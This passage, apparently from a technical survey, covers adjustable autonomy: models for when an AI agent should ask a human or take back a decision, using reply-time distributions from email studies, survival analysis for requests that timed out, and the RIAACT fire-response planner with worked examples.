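Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible controllers to find out whether longer strategies were useful elsewhere. Each controller had a constant hazard rate and decision quality. One controller in each group was an agent that could decide instantly but had the group's lowest decision quality. They also varied the penalty for postponements, the length of postponements, and how fast the exponential wait cost grew.

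In 70% of these groups, the best strategy had more than one transfer of control. When wait costs grew very slowly, the agent usually did best to give control to the best decision-maker and leave it there. When they grew quickly, the agent usually did best to give that decision-maker a brief chance to respond and then decide itself. The longer strategies were most common when wait costs grew at rates between these two, although they usually had fewer than eight actions.

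The 70% figure describes randomly generated problems, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems need several transfers. It also doesn't measure how much those transfers help. In the office row of the table above, HDA is the best of the four calculated strategies, but it beats HA by only 0.15 out of about 42. A designer might reasonably prefer HA there because it is simpler.

The model also reproduced results from a different kind of system. Goodrich and colleagues had tested four ways of controlling a team of robots, from full remote control to full autonomy, while varying how much the operator neglected them. Performance fell less with neglect when the robots had more autonomy. Scerri and colleagues represented each control method as a strategy and neglect as a lower chance of response, and the model produced curves with a similar shape. They chose the decision qualities and wait costs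 to suit each method after the experiment, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

In tests of Friday's planner, the number of situations in which Friday asked the user rose and then fell as the designers increased the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting. The same pattern had appeared with the penalty for postponing a meeting, but the fall had a different cause. When the waiting penalty was very high, Friday decided alone, even though its decisions were poor, to avoid the risk of a slow reply. At the highest waiting penalties, postponing a third time also became worthwhile despite the high penalty for doing so.

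These counts give every situation in the policy equal weight, however rarely it occurs, so they don't show how many messages a user would receive. But they give some idea of how accurate the designers' estimates had to be. Small changes made little difference around the settings Friday used, but elsewhere they could alter the policy a great deal, especially when the designers varied the value of holding a meeting without the user. A team that applied the method to another task would have to repeat this check.

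### Several questions for one person

All of these calculations treat a single decision in isolation, which Scerri and colleagues recognized as a limitation. With the earlier numbers, suppose three agents each have a question for the same user, who answers one at a time and takes five minutes on average for each. Each agent calculates that asking is worth +5, so all three ask. But the expected waits are 5, 10 and 15 minutes, so the requests are worth +5, 0 and −5. Together they gain nothing, while one request alone would have gained 5.

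*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this kind of competition. Each agent has a task with one missing piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. It can search old records for the answer, work on parts of the task that don't need it, or ask the person. In each period the person is available with a fixed probability and can answer at most one question. The response time therefore depends on which other questions are waiting.

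Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that considers each task separately can always be optimal. They also find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier. The answer may arrive while it is working, so the wait may not delay the task, unlike in the meeting example, where everyone is stuck until the decision arrives. An agent can also keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

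An exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues instead calculate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and combine the results. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, which were small enough to solve exactly, their method's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% lower than with three common rules for when to ask. For larger cases, they guarantee a cost of at most twice the optimum when only the person can supply the remaining information. The method also needs a central controller for all the agents, which may not exist if a person uses agents from several companies.

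A similar problem arises when an AI system sends difficult queries to a group of experts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected loss from a language model's error with the total loss from sending the query to the experts, including the delay to later queries. Suppose an error carries a loss of 50 and the model is right 85% of the time when it is this confident. The expected loss from letting the model answer is 7.5, so the system should send the query to the experts only if the total loss from doing so is lower.

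The length of the queue can change this comparison a lot. If the experts have a fixed probability of finishing one query each round, and never finish more than one, the expected total waiting time for b queries is proportional to b(b + 1)/2. Doubling the queue from five queries to ten raises this figure from 15 to 55, so the expected total wait more than triples.

### Unknown response times and mistaken answers

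The model of Scerri and colleagues requires estimates of response times and decision qualities before the agent can compare strategies. Suppose the agent in the postponement example thinks the user is equally likely to be at her desk or away from it. Her mean response time is 5 minutes at her desk and 60 minutes away from it. Asking with no time limit is then worth −22.5 on average. Asking with a 15-minute limit while postponing the meeting is worth about +2.9, the best of the four strategies. If the agent knew where she was, it could choose the best strategy for each case and average 3.25, only about 0.35 more.

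Agents can also learn some of these quantities during use. The system that Saketos and colleagues study learns how often the language model is right at each level of confidence. It gets this information only when an expert reviews an answer, which may happen much later. If a few early reviews make the model look more accurate than it is, the system may stop sending similar queries to experts and never get the reviews that would correct the estimate. To prevent this, the algorithm uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, so it sends more queries to experts while there are few reviews.

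Even in the worst case, the total extra loss from learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so the extra loss per query shrinks over time. The main analysis assumes that the experts' speed is known, but Saketos and colleagues extend it to cases where it is unknown. Their system can't withdraw a query from the queue, so it has no fallback if the experts are slower than expected.

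Saketos et al. and Wang et al. both assume that people answer correctly. Friday's planner relied on the same assumption, although the formulas don't require it. The assumption may be reasonable when a user answers a question about her own plans, but it is less safe when she has to judge an unfamiliar situation quickly. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe's *RIAACT* (2008) reports that human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse in disaster-response simulations.

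The formulas can account for a person's mistakes by using a lower value for their decision quality. If the user in the meeting example is right 70% of the time instead of 90%, her decision quality falls from 10 to 6, and the break-even mean response time from ten minutes to six. If she is right less than 40% of the time, the agent should decide alone even if she would answer immediately.

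## How long to wait: email replies and the shape of the distribution

The formula for H(T)A gives the value of a plan for a chosen time limit T, but it doesn't give the best T. Scerri and colleagues note in passing that an agent can find the best time for a transfer by differentiating the expected utility and setting the derivative to zero. This gives a short rule that uses only the hazard rate, the difference in decision quality and the rate at which the wait cost grows. Two users with the same average response time can have different hazard rates, and so can need very different time limits.

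### When to stop waiting

Suppose both decision qualities stay constant, and call the difference between them the quality gap, G = Q − q. The agent has set a limit T and considers extending it by a very short time dt. With probability f(T)dt, the user's reply arrives in the extra time and the team gets her decision instead of the agent's, which is a gain of G. With probability S(T), she has not replied by T, and the team bears an extra wait cost of W′(T)dt, where W′ is the rate at which the wait cost grows. Because f(T) = h(T) × S(T), the expected utility changes with T at the rate

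dEU/dT = f(T) × G − S(T) × W′(T) = S(T) × (h(T) × G − W′(T))

The agent should therefore keep waiting while

h(T) × G > W′(T)

With a gap of 10 and a hazard rate of 0.2 per minute, another minute of waiting gains about 2, so waiting is worthwhile if that minute's delay loses 1. If the hazard rate has fallen to 0.05, another minute gains only 0.5, and the agent should take control back. The rule also holds when some requests never get an answer, since S(T) includes them. If the agent's own decision improves as it waits, the left side also includes the rate of improvement.

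The rule only compares stopping now with stopping a moment later, so it can mislead an agent when the hazard rate starts low and then rises. Nobody can read and answer a question in the first second, but that is no reason to give up after one second. A safer calculation adds up the whole wait. Compared with deciding immediately, asking with a limit of T gains

G × F(T) − ∫(0→T) S(t) × W′(t) dt

The expected gain from waiting up to a time limit T is the quality gap times the chance of a reply within T, minus the expected loss from waiting. The best limit is the T that maximizes this gain. If no T makes the gain larger than the loss from interrupting the user, the agent should not ask.

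After the deadline, W′ is zero, so any chance of a reply justifies waiting if the decision still has value. If the decision has become useless, the gap is zero too, so waiting gains nothing.

### Whether to take control back at all

Scerri and colleagues' Lemma 1 deals with the broader choice between setting some time limit and setting none. The agent should eventually take control back if, at some time t, the expected cost of leaving control with the user from then on is greater than the quality gap. With τ as the response time, the condition is

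E[W(τ) | τ > t] − W(t) > G

The first term is the expected wait cost when the reply comes, given that none has come by t. The formula printed with the lemma leaves out this condition because it does not divide the density by S(t). The planner's transition probabilities have the same omission. Suppose the mean response time is five minutes, the hazard rate is constant, the wait cost rises by 1 each minute and the user has been silent for five minutes. The expected further cost is 5, but the printed formula gives about −1.3. An agent using that formula could conclude that the expected further cost had fallen, when it stays at 5 for as long as the user is silent.

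When the hazard rate ρ and the loss c per minute of waiting are constant, both sides of the stopping rule are constant too. If ρG is greater than c, the agent should ask and wait without limit. If ρG is less than c, it should not ask. The threshold is a mean response time of G/c, the ten minutes found earlier. Scerri and colleagues draw the same conclusion from Lemma 1, even for cases where the total loss from waiting could become large.

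A finite time limit above zero therefore needs a further reason. One is a wait cost that accelerates. With the cost W(t) = ωe^(ωt) that Scerri and colleagues use for meetings, W′(t) = ω²e^(ωt), and the two sides of the rule are equal when ρG = ω²e^(ωT). Solving for T gives

T = ln(ρ × G / ω²) / ω

If ρG is no greater than ω², the agent should decide immediately. The table gives the best limit for each of the two response times from Electric Elves, with a gap of 10.

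| Growth rate ω (per minute) | Mean response time 5 minutes | Mean response time 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 0.2 | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 0.5 | 4 minutes | Don't ask |

The limit depends on the logarithm of the quality gap, so it is not very sensitive to the gap's size. At ω = 0.1, doubling the gap from 10 to 20 adds only seven minutes. The growth rate matters far more, and it is the quantity a designer is least likely to have measured.

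The other possible reason for a time limit is a hazard rate that falls as the silence goes on. Most of the evidence on whether it falls comes from email replies.

### Power law or lognormal

*The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) argued that the constant-rate model is wrong for many human activities. It used records of several thousand email users and showed reply times for one of them. For that user, the density of reply times t seemed to fall in proportion to 1/t, a power law with an exponent of 1. In such a distribution, roughly as many replies arrive after 10 to 100 minutes as after 1 to 10. A few replies take extremely long, so researchers call the distribution heavy-tailed.

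Barabási explained this pattern with a simple model of a person's to-do list. Each task has a random priority. At each step the person nearly always does the task with the highest priority, and a new task takes its place. An urgent message gets an answer almost at once, while an unimportant one has to wait as more important tasks keep arriving ahead of it. Simulated waiting times had the 1/t tail even with only two tasks on the list. When the simulated person chose tasks at random, waiting times were exponential. Doing tasks in order of arrival also gives an exponential tail, if the tasks don't vary too much in length.

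*Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, by Daniel Stouffer, Dean Malmgren and Luís Amaral, disputed both Barabási's data analysis and his model. They pointed out that his example user seemed to answer most often in under five seconds, which is too fast to read a message and write a reply. They proposed a lognormal distribution instead, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve.

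Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral expanded their analysis in a longer paper, *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*. They examined the database Barabási had used, which covers 3,188 accounts at a university over 83 days. They compared how well each distribution fitted the reply times of the 724 users with enough replies, updating the probability of each distribution user by user. The power law's probability fell to practically zero, even when they started it at 95%. The best description combined two lognormals, one for a larger group of replies that typically took about an hour and one for a smaller group that typically took about two days.

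They also calculated that, with the settings Barabási used, the to-do list would need about ten million tasks to settle into a stable pattern, which would take someone sending 100 emails a day around 300 years. Once the list had settled, it would contain only very unimportant tasks, so the person would do nearly every new task the moment it arrived.

In *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, Barabási, Goh and Vazquez conceded that a lognormal might fit some users as well as a power law. They argued that both curves contain the same 1/t factor and that the email records were too short to tell them apart. They also considered the very short times irrelevant to a claim about the tail, and objected that their critics had no mechanism to explain a lognormal. Johansen, in *Comment on A.-L. Barabasi, Nature 435 207-211 (2005)*, shared this objection and preferred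 a power law with a shift in time, because people don't read new messages instantly.

Part of the disagreement was about when to start measuring the reply time. Barabási, Goh and Vazquez wanted to count from when the user first sees a message, which they estimated from the next email she sent to anyone. That is reasonable for testing a theory of priorities, but an agent that needs a decision has to count from when it sends the request, because the team is also waiting before she sees it.

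The statistical evidence is strong against a pure power law but weaker for any particular replacement. The database does not mark which emails are replies, so both sides counted the next email from B to A as B's answer, even if it came three days later and was about something else. This may have produced some of the very long times. A lognormal also fits other timings of human work. *Human Behavior And Lognormal Distribution. A Kinetic Description* (2018) reports a good fit to 280,000 service times from call centres, though these measure how long a job takes rather than how long it waits.

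Each proposed distribution has a falling hazard rate over most of its range. The two sides therefore agree on the important point for setting a time limit, which is that the longer a sender has already waited, the longer the remaining wait is likely to be.

### Two million email users

Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, had far more data and could identify replies better because they used subject lines to reconstruct threads. They studied 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users, about two million people, who had each sent the other at least five replies. The median reply time was 47 minutes and the most common was two minutes. More than 90% of replies arrived within a day, but the mean reply time was 1,157 minutes, or over 19 hours, because a small share took far longer.

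For a prediction test, Kooti and colleagues divided replies into three groups of nearly equal size, with boundaries at 15 and 164 minutes. These boundaries let us compare the data with simple distributions that have the same median or mean.

| Answered within | Kooti and colleagues | Lognormal, same median and mean | Exponential, same mean | Exponential, same median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 33.5% | 33% | 1% | 20% |
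| 47 minutes | 50% | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| 164 minutes | 66.6% | 69% | 13% | 91% |
| 1 day | Over 90% | 91% | 71% | Nearly 100% |

Neither exponential fits these four points even roughly. The lognormal fits them well, but it puts the most common reply time at about five seconds instead of two minutes, so it is only a convenient approximation.

The shares also give a rough hazard rate without assuming a particular curve. It averages about 0.027 per minute in the first 15 minutes, 0.005 from then until 164 minutes, and 0.001 over the rest of the day. With a quality gap of 10, waiting is worthwhile at first if the loss from each minute of delay is below about 0.27. That threshold falls to about 0.05 after 15 minutes and about 0.01 after 164 minutes.

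These figures probably understate how long an agent would wait for a reply, because they cover only emails that got a reply, between people who regularly answer each other. Yang, Dumais and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Predicting Enterprise Email Reply Behavior*, noted that most email research relied on consumer accounts or small surveys and that researchers had published much less about email at work.

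Newer data on work messages are less direct evidence of response times. *The Attention-Directing Ability of Teams* (2026) measured the time between successive actions in 79 project channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, but an action may not be a response to the one before it. The distribution was again heavy-tailed, with a median on the order of minutes and a mean of about an hour and a half.

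*A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter* (2021) reports an average first response time of 220 seconds across 173,278 conversations among software developers, with 80% getting a response within 343 seconds. An exponential distribution with the same mean would reach 80% at 354 seconds, so it fits well at that point. There are two reasons not to apply this result to a single user. Anyone in the chat room could answer, which makes the first reply faster and any one person's absence less important. The longest response time was also only 21 minutes, so the method of grouping messages into conversations may have left out slower replies.

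### Same average, different time limit

To see how much the shape matters, suppose the quality gap is 10 and each minute of waiting reduces the payoff by 1. The user's response time is lognormal with a median of five minutes, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of σ = 1.5, so about two-thirds of replies arrive between 1 and 22 minutes after the request. The mean is 5 × e^(1.5²/2), or about 15.4 minutes. The table gives the gain from asking rather than deciding immediately, for this user and for one whose response time is exponential with the same mean.

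| Time limit | Lognormal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| 5.7 minutes | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| 15 minutes | +0.8 | −3.4 |
| 60 minutes | −2.1 | −5.3 |
| None | −5.4 | −5.4 |

For the exponential user, the hazard rate is always 1/15.4, or 0.065 per minute. Multiplying it by the gap gives 0.65, which is less than the waiting penalty of 1, so the agent should never ask. The lognormal user's hazard rate climbs to about 0.18 within the first minute, then declines. It falls below 0.1 at about 5.7 minutes, when waiting stops being worthwhile. By then she has answered 53% of requests. If she hasn't answered, the expected further wait has grown from 15.4 minutes to about 25, and after an hour without a reply it is 78 minutes.

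Lemma 1 applies to this user from the start and correctly rules out waiting without a limit, because the expected wait cost of 15.4 is greater than the gap of 10. But an agent that compared only two strategies, asking without a limit and deciding alone, would decide alone and miss the gain of 1.5.

A designer who fitted an exponential to the median of five minutes would make the opposite mistake. The fitted mean would be 7.2 minutes, so the model would predict a gain of 2.8 from waiting without limit, but the actual result would be a loss of 5.4. The limit doesn't have to be exact, since any limit between 2 and 12 minutes gains about 1 or more for this user.

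Under a power law, whether the agent should ask depends heavily on how quickly the fastest replies come. Suppose response times follow the 1/t law from six seconds to 10,000 minutes, or about a week. The median is then 32 minutes and the mean over 14 hours, but the agent should still ask, because about a fifth of replies come in the first 66 seconds. Asking, then taking control back after 66 seconds without a reply, gains 1.1. If the fastest possible reply takes a minute instead of six seconds, asking always loses. An agent choosing a time limit therefore has to account for the very short times, which Barabási, Goh and Vazquez could set aside in a debate about the tail.

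### Why the hazard rate falls

The hazard rate can fall even if no individual becomes less responsive over time, because the data may combine situations with different constant rates. In the earlier example, the user was equally likely to be at her desk or away from it, with mean response times of 5 and 60 minutes. Her average hazard rate is 0.108 per minute when the agent asks. If she hasn't replied after a minute, the probability that she is at her desk has fallen from 50% to 45%, and the average hazard rate has fallen to 0.1 per minute.

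With a gap of 10 and a penalty of 1 per minute, an agent that doesn't know where the user is should take control back at about that time, and asking her gains only 0.04. If the agent knows her location, the average gain is 2.5. When the agent can't postpone the meeting, finding out where the user is helps far more than choosing the best time limit.

Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, found that a mixture of this kind could account for the heavy tail in the time between the emails a person sends. In their model, the chance of starting an email session varies with the hour and the day of the week, and during a session the person sends further emails at a constant rate. They tested the model on 394 accounts and could reject it at the 5% significance level for only one, while the power law failed for 344. They studied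 gaps between sent emails rather than replies, so the result doesn't settle the argument about reply times. But it supports the way Friday's planner worked, which was to assume a constant chance of a reply until the user moved, when the chance changed.

The hazard rate can also rise again because of the time of day. Kooti and colleagues found that people replied much more slowly to emails that arrived at night or on weekends. A user who is asleep at 3 a.m. is unlikely to answer in the next hour, but her hazard rate will jump when she wakes up. If the decision can wait until noon, the agent should not treat a night of silence as a refusal.

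Deadlines may have a similar effect. *Time-Varying Priority Queuing Models for Human Dynamics* (2011) extends the to-do list model to tasks whose priority rises or falls as they wait. If someone puts off a question about a presentation until the day before the answer is due, their hazard rate is low for most of the wait and high at the end. In both cases, the agent needs to calculate over the whole wait, because the moment-by-moment rule would make it stop waiting too early.

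### Estimating response times from requests that timed out

An agent that stops waiting at a time limit can't observe how long slower responses would have taken. Suppose an agent sends 100 questions to a user's handheld device, where the true mean response time is 60 minutes with a constant hazard rate, and takes control back whenever five minutes pass without a reply. It receives about eight replies, which arrive after 2.5 minutes on average. Averaging only those replies would make the user seem faster on the handheld than at her desk. Counting each unanswered request as five minutes raises the average to only 4.8 minutes, still far below the true mean. *A Recurrent Neural Network Survival Model* (2018) warns of the same error in estimating when people will return to a website, where the average is still too low even if it includes the time since each absent user's last visit.

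Survival analysis, which statisticians developed to study times until death, avoids this error. It treats an unanswered request as right-censored, meaning that the response time is known only to be longer than the limit. *Modeling Time to Open of Emails with a Latent State* (2019) treats an email this way if the recipient has not opened it within a chosen period, such as three hours. To fit a distribution, the agent finds the parameters that make its records most likely. A reply at time t contributes the density f(t) to the likelihood, and a request with no reply by the limit T contributes the unanswered share S(T).

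If the hazard rate is constant, the best estimate of it is the number of replies divided by the total time spent waiting. The eight replies took 20 minutes altogether, and the 92 unanswered requests took 460 minutes. Eight replies in 480 minutes is one per 60 minutes, which is the correct rate.

The agent can also estimate the distribution without choosing a curve, by calculating a hazard rate for each minute as in the earlier table. Suppose users answer 40 of 100 requests in the first minute. The agent then closes 20 of the other 60 for reasons unrelated to the users, and users answer 10 of the remaining 40 in the second minute. The hazard rates are 0.40 and 0.25, so the estimated unanswered share after two minutes is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. Dividing the 50 unanswered requests by the original 100 would give 0.50, because that method treats the 20 closed requests as if they had stayed open without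 a reply.

However, survival methods can't recover reply times the agent never observed. If it always stops waiting after five minutes, it can't tell a slow user from one who will never answer, and its estimate of the mean reply time depends entirely on the curve the designer assumes. It can learn whether five minutes is too long, but not whether it is too short. To find out, it could record when late answers arrive, even after it has decided, or occasionally wait longer when a delay would do little harm.

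The standard methods also assume that when observation stops is unrelated to the response time, once the analysis accounts for known features of the case. *NeuralSurv* (2025) states this assumption. A fixed time limit satisfies it, but an agent that takes control back early whenever its user seems busy violates it, unless the agent records the signs of busyness and includes them in the model. Otherwise, the requests that remain open come mostly from users who are free to answer, and the estimated response times will be too short.

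### Hour, channel and person

Kooti and colleagues' results suggest some features to record, including the device used to reply. The median reply time was 28 minutes from phones, 57 from tablets and 62 from desktop computers. In Electric Elves, the handheld device had been much slower than the workstation. Phones changed a great deal between the two studies, but the comparisons also measure different things. Kooti and colleagues identified the device from signatures in the reply, so their phone figure covers only people who answered by phone, not everyone who received a message on one.

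Median reply times rose with age, from 13 minutes for teenagers to 47 for people over 50. The median was 56 minutes for emails with attachments and 32 for those without. Men's median was 24 minutes and women's was 28, but the overall median was 47, so these three figures can't all cover the same replies. The reported times are therefore more useful for comparing groups than as absolute values.

In a study by Kooti and colleagues, the most informative single predictor of how quickly someone would reply to an email was that person's past median reply time. Their model used 83 features to predict whether a reply would be fast, medium or slow. It was right about 56% of the time, compared with 33% for always guessing the largest group. When it only had to separate replies sent within 15 minutes from those sent after 164 minutes, it was right 79.5% of the time. *Predicting the First Response Latency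 of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests* (2023) found something similar for proposed changes to software, where contributors with a history of timely responses tended to respond faster. An agent with a new user could start with the reply times of similar people and rely more on that user's own record as it grows.

An agent that recorded only its user's replies would wrongly conclude that she was most responsive on her busiest days. Kooti and colleagues found that as people received more emails in a day, they replied faster but to a smaller share of them. The share fell from about 25% to less than 5% at around 100 emails a day. Much of that mail was advertising that needed no answer, but the share also fell for emails from personal contacts.

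*Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, deals with this problem by separately estimating the chance of a reply and how quickly a reply comes if there is one. An agent could do the same for its user. Suppose she answers 90% of questions on a quiet day, taking six minutes on average, and 40% on a busy day, taking four. With a gap of 10, asking can gain at most 9 on the quiet day and 4 on the busy one, before subtracting any loss from waiting, so the faster replies on the busy day would not make up for the missing ones.

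## A disaster-response simulation with seconds to decide

An agent waiting for an email reply can often wait an hour without harm. Nathan Schurr, Janusz Marecki and Milind Tambe studied a case in which the team has a few seconds before a fire spreads. Their planner, RIAACT (Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time), decides when a team of agents should give a decision to a human commander, when it should take the decision back, and whether the two sides have time to settle a disagreement. Schurr and colleagues published a first version in 2008. The version in their longer paper, *Improving Adjustable Autonomy Strategies for Time-Critical Domains* (2009), allowed the team to stop an action partway through.

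### Six fire engines and a commander

The experiments ran in DEFACTO, a simulator that *The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) presents as a training tool for incident commanders. Software agents play the fire engines and police cars, so a trainee can direct a large response without many human participants.

In the RIAACT scenario, two high-rises are burning and six agents each control a fire engine. Either the agents or the commander must decide how to divide the engines between the fires. At the deadline, the fires spread to neighboring buildings and nobody can control them any more. Up to ten buildings can catch fire, and the score is the number saved.

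Unlike in the meeting example, the wait cost is therefore zero until the deadline, after which a decision is worth nothing. A decision made with five seconds left is worth as much as one made with eight, as long as the engines can still carry it out.

The commander sees the whole scene but can't keep track of what each engine faces. An engine might be next to a fire that looks small on the commander's screen but is about to spread. The designers therefore dropped the assumption, built into Friday's planner, that the person is always right.

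### Agreement and disagreement

RIAACT represents a team decision with seven states. In two of them, nobody has decided yet, and either the agents or the commander has control. In four others, one side has made a decision and the other either accepts or disputes it. The last state is the finished task. The agents dispute the commander's decision if they expect it to lower the team's reward substantially. If they have too little information to object, the decision counts as accepted.

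Four actions connect these states. A controller can transfer control or decide. After a decision, the team can execute it or, if it is disputed, try to resolve the disagreement first. In the 2009 paper's example, each side's decision has a 50% chance of being disputed, and the outcomes have these values:

| Who decided | Agreed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6 | 5 |
| Commander | 10 | 7.5 |

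The commander's average decision quality is thus 8.75 and the agents' is 5.5. The 2008 paper gives 6 instead of 10 for an agreed decision by the commander. This is probably a misprint, because resolving a dispute with the commander would then make the outcome worse, but the paper says that resolution leads to higher rewards.

The duration of every action is uncertain. Transferring control and each of the agents' own steps take half a second on average. The commander takes an average of three seconds to decide, with a standard deviation of one second. RIAACT requires a distribution for how long the two sides take to settle a dispute, but does not specify how they settle it. The designers varied this distribution in their experiments.

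Six agents could also raise the same objection six times, which would use up the commander's few seconds. The agents avoid this by sharing the policy and committing to each action as a team. When one agent detects a problem with the commander's decision, the whole team commits to resolving it, and any agent that learns the dispute is over or can't be settled tells the others. Acting as a team also let the designers plan each decision once instead of computing a joint plan for six decision-makers, which would have taken far longer.

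### Planning in continuous time

Friday's planner divided the wait into short steps. When everything happens within a few seconds, long steps can miss the moment when the agent should act, and short steps multiply the number of states. In *A Fast Analytical Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Real-Valued Resources*, Marecki, Koenig and Tambe give the example of a Mars rover with five possible locations and four units of time. Dividing each unit into hundredths produces 2,000 states.

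That number alone would be manageable. With the 8.7-second deadline that Schurr and colleagues used in the simulator, seven states and steps of a hundredth of a second would make about 6,100 combinations, roughly twice as many as Friday's planner handled for a meeting. The number grows much faster if the planner must also record how long the current action has been running, because there are then about 380,000 possible combinations of time elapsed and time left for an action.

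In RIAACT, each state instead has a function that gives its expected reward for any amount of time left. If t is the time left in state s, the value is

V(s, t) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ∫(0→t) p(u) × (R + V(s′, t − u)) du

Here a is an action, p(u) is the density of its duration, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and R is the reward for reaching that state. The integral stops at t because an action that finishes after the deadline earns no reward. The planner calculates this value for each action and picks the action with the highest value. The best action changes at the times where the value functions of two actions cross.

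For example, the agents take an average of half a second to execute an agreed decision, with an exponential distribution. With t seconds left, execution is therefore worth 6 × (1 − e^(−2t)), which is 5.19 with one second left and 5.89 with two. If the agents haven't decided yet, they need two such steps, deciding and then executing, which together are worth 5.5 × (1 − e^(−2t) × (1 + 2t)), or 3.27 with one second left and 5.00 with two.

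Marecki and colleagues' solver stores each of these functions as a short list of coefficients, so 5.5 × (1 − e^(−2t)) becomes [5.5, 5.5]. Adding another exponential step with the same average repeats the first coefficient, giving [5.5, 5.5, 5.5], so the solver never has to compute the integral numerically. On the rover problem, they report that it found a policy within 1% of the optimum in 2 milliseconds, compared with 1,000 milliseconds for the leading earlier method.

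### Building a duration from exponential phases

This shortcut works only if every duration is exponential, and the commander's decision time is not. An exponential distribution with a mean of three seconds has a constant hazard rate, so the commander would be more likely to decide in the first tenth of a second than in any later tenth.

The solver gets around this by splitting an action into a chain of phases, each with an exponential duration. Each phase has a constant hazard rate, but the action rarely finishes at once because it has to pass through several phases. For example, Marecki and colleagues approximate a normal distribution (mean 2, deviation 1) with three phases that last about 0.7 each, skipping the third 3% of the time. The solver then gives every phase the same rate by adding a small chance that a phase repeats.

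The chain in this example has a mean of about 2.07 and a deviation of about 1.2, so it is more spread out than the original. No choice of rates can fully correct the excess spread. The deviation of an exponential phase equals its mean, so a chain of n phases can't have a deviation below its mean divided by √n. With three phases and a mean of three seconds, the smallest possible deviation is 1.73 seconds, but the commander's is supposed to be 1. Matching a deviation of 1 second would take nine phases.

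The difference is largest in the tails. Under a normal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, the commander has a 2% chance of taking longer than 5 seconds. With three equal phases and the same total mean, the chance is about 12%.

The normal distribution allows negative durations, which are impossible. The designers used a mean of 9 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds for resolving a dispute, which puts about 3.6% of durations below zero. A simulator has to discard or change these, and discarding them raises the mean to about 9.4 seconds. A lognormal or gamma distribution would have avoided the problem.

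Phases also make the plan harder to carry out, because they exist only in the model and the agents can't observe which phase a person is in. *Planning and execution with phase transitions* treats the phase as a hidden part of the state and calculates a probability for each possible phase from what the agent can observe. RIAACT estimates these probabilities by simulation.

Suppose a dispute takes nine seconds on average, in three phases averaging three seconds each, and has lasted six seconds so far. There is a 20% chance that it is in the first phase and a 40% chance for each of the other two. It can end only from the third phase, so the hazard rate is 0.40/3, or about 0.13 per second. After three seconds, the rate was half that.

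The hazard rate in this model therefore rises with time, while for email replies it mostly fell. An agent breaks off the discussion because the deadline is close, not because silence has made an answer less likely.

### When to hand over control

According to Schurr and colleagues, the agents' best action until 3.9 seconds before the deadline is to give the decision to the commander, whose decisions are better on average. After that, the agents should decide themselves. If the commander already has control, the commander should keep it until 3.6 seconds before the deadline and then transfer it to the agents.

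The two thresholds differ because a transfer takes time in either direction. Between 3.9 and 3.6 seconds, whoever has control should keep it.

These thresholds can be checked roughly by adding up the durations. With 3.6 seconds left, a commander who starts to decide has about a 55% chance of deciding and having the engines act in time, so that option is worth 0.55 × 8.75 = 4.8. The agents need half a second each to take control, decide and execute, and have a 97% chance of completing all three steps. Transferring control to them is worth 0.97 × 5.5, or about 5.4. The two options are equal at about 3.8 seconds, close to the published threshold of 3.6.

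The same calculation gives about 4.4 seconds for the agents' threshold, compared with the published 3.9. If an agreed decision by the commander were worth only 6, the commander's threshold would rise to about 4.5 seconds, further from its published value. This is another sign that the 6 is a misprint.

Approximating the normal distribution with three phases lowers the commander's threshold only slightly, from about 3.8 seconds to 3.7, because the two distributions give similar probabilities near the mean.

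### When to settle a disagreement

Suppose the commander objects to the agents' decision. Executing it anyway is worth 5, and an agreed decision would be worth 6. If the team can't stop a discussion once it has started, starting one risks 5 to gain 1. The team should therefore start only if it has at least a five-in-six (83%) chance of finishing in time.

When the discussion lasts 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5, it has an 83% chance of ending within 13.8 seconds. Executing the decision takes about another half second. The planner's threshold is 14.8 seconds, and if less time is left, the team should execute the disputed decision at once.

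The 2009 paper removes this restriction, which came from Marecki and colleagues' solver. If the team can break off the discussion at any time and return to its original, disputed decision, trying to resolve the dispute is worthwhile when at least 5.2 seconds remain before the deadline. The team now needs only enough time to act if the discussion doesn't finish, rather than confidence that it will. Execution takes half a second on average, so a team that stops talking with three seconds left still has a 99.8% chance of carrying out its original decision.

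At 5.2 seconds the gain is tiny, since the discussion will probably not end in the two seconds or so before the team has to stop it. Interruption helps more when there is some time to talk but not enough to be sure of finishing. With 8.7 seconds left and a disputed decision by the commander, the team can compare three options:

- Executing the decision immediately is worth about 7.5.
- Starting a discussion that the team can't interrupt is worth about 4.4, because the chance of settling the dispute and acting in time is only 44%.
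- Discussing it for up to 5.7 seconds, then executing the original decision if necessary, is worth about 8.1. The chance of agreement within that time is about 25%, and agreement adds 2.5.

Starting a discussion gains the team 0.6 of a building if the team can interrupt it, but without that option the team would do best to avoid discussion. The discussion has a time limit of 5.7 seconds, and the disputed decision is the fallback if time runs out.

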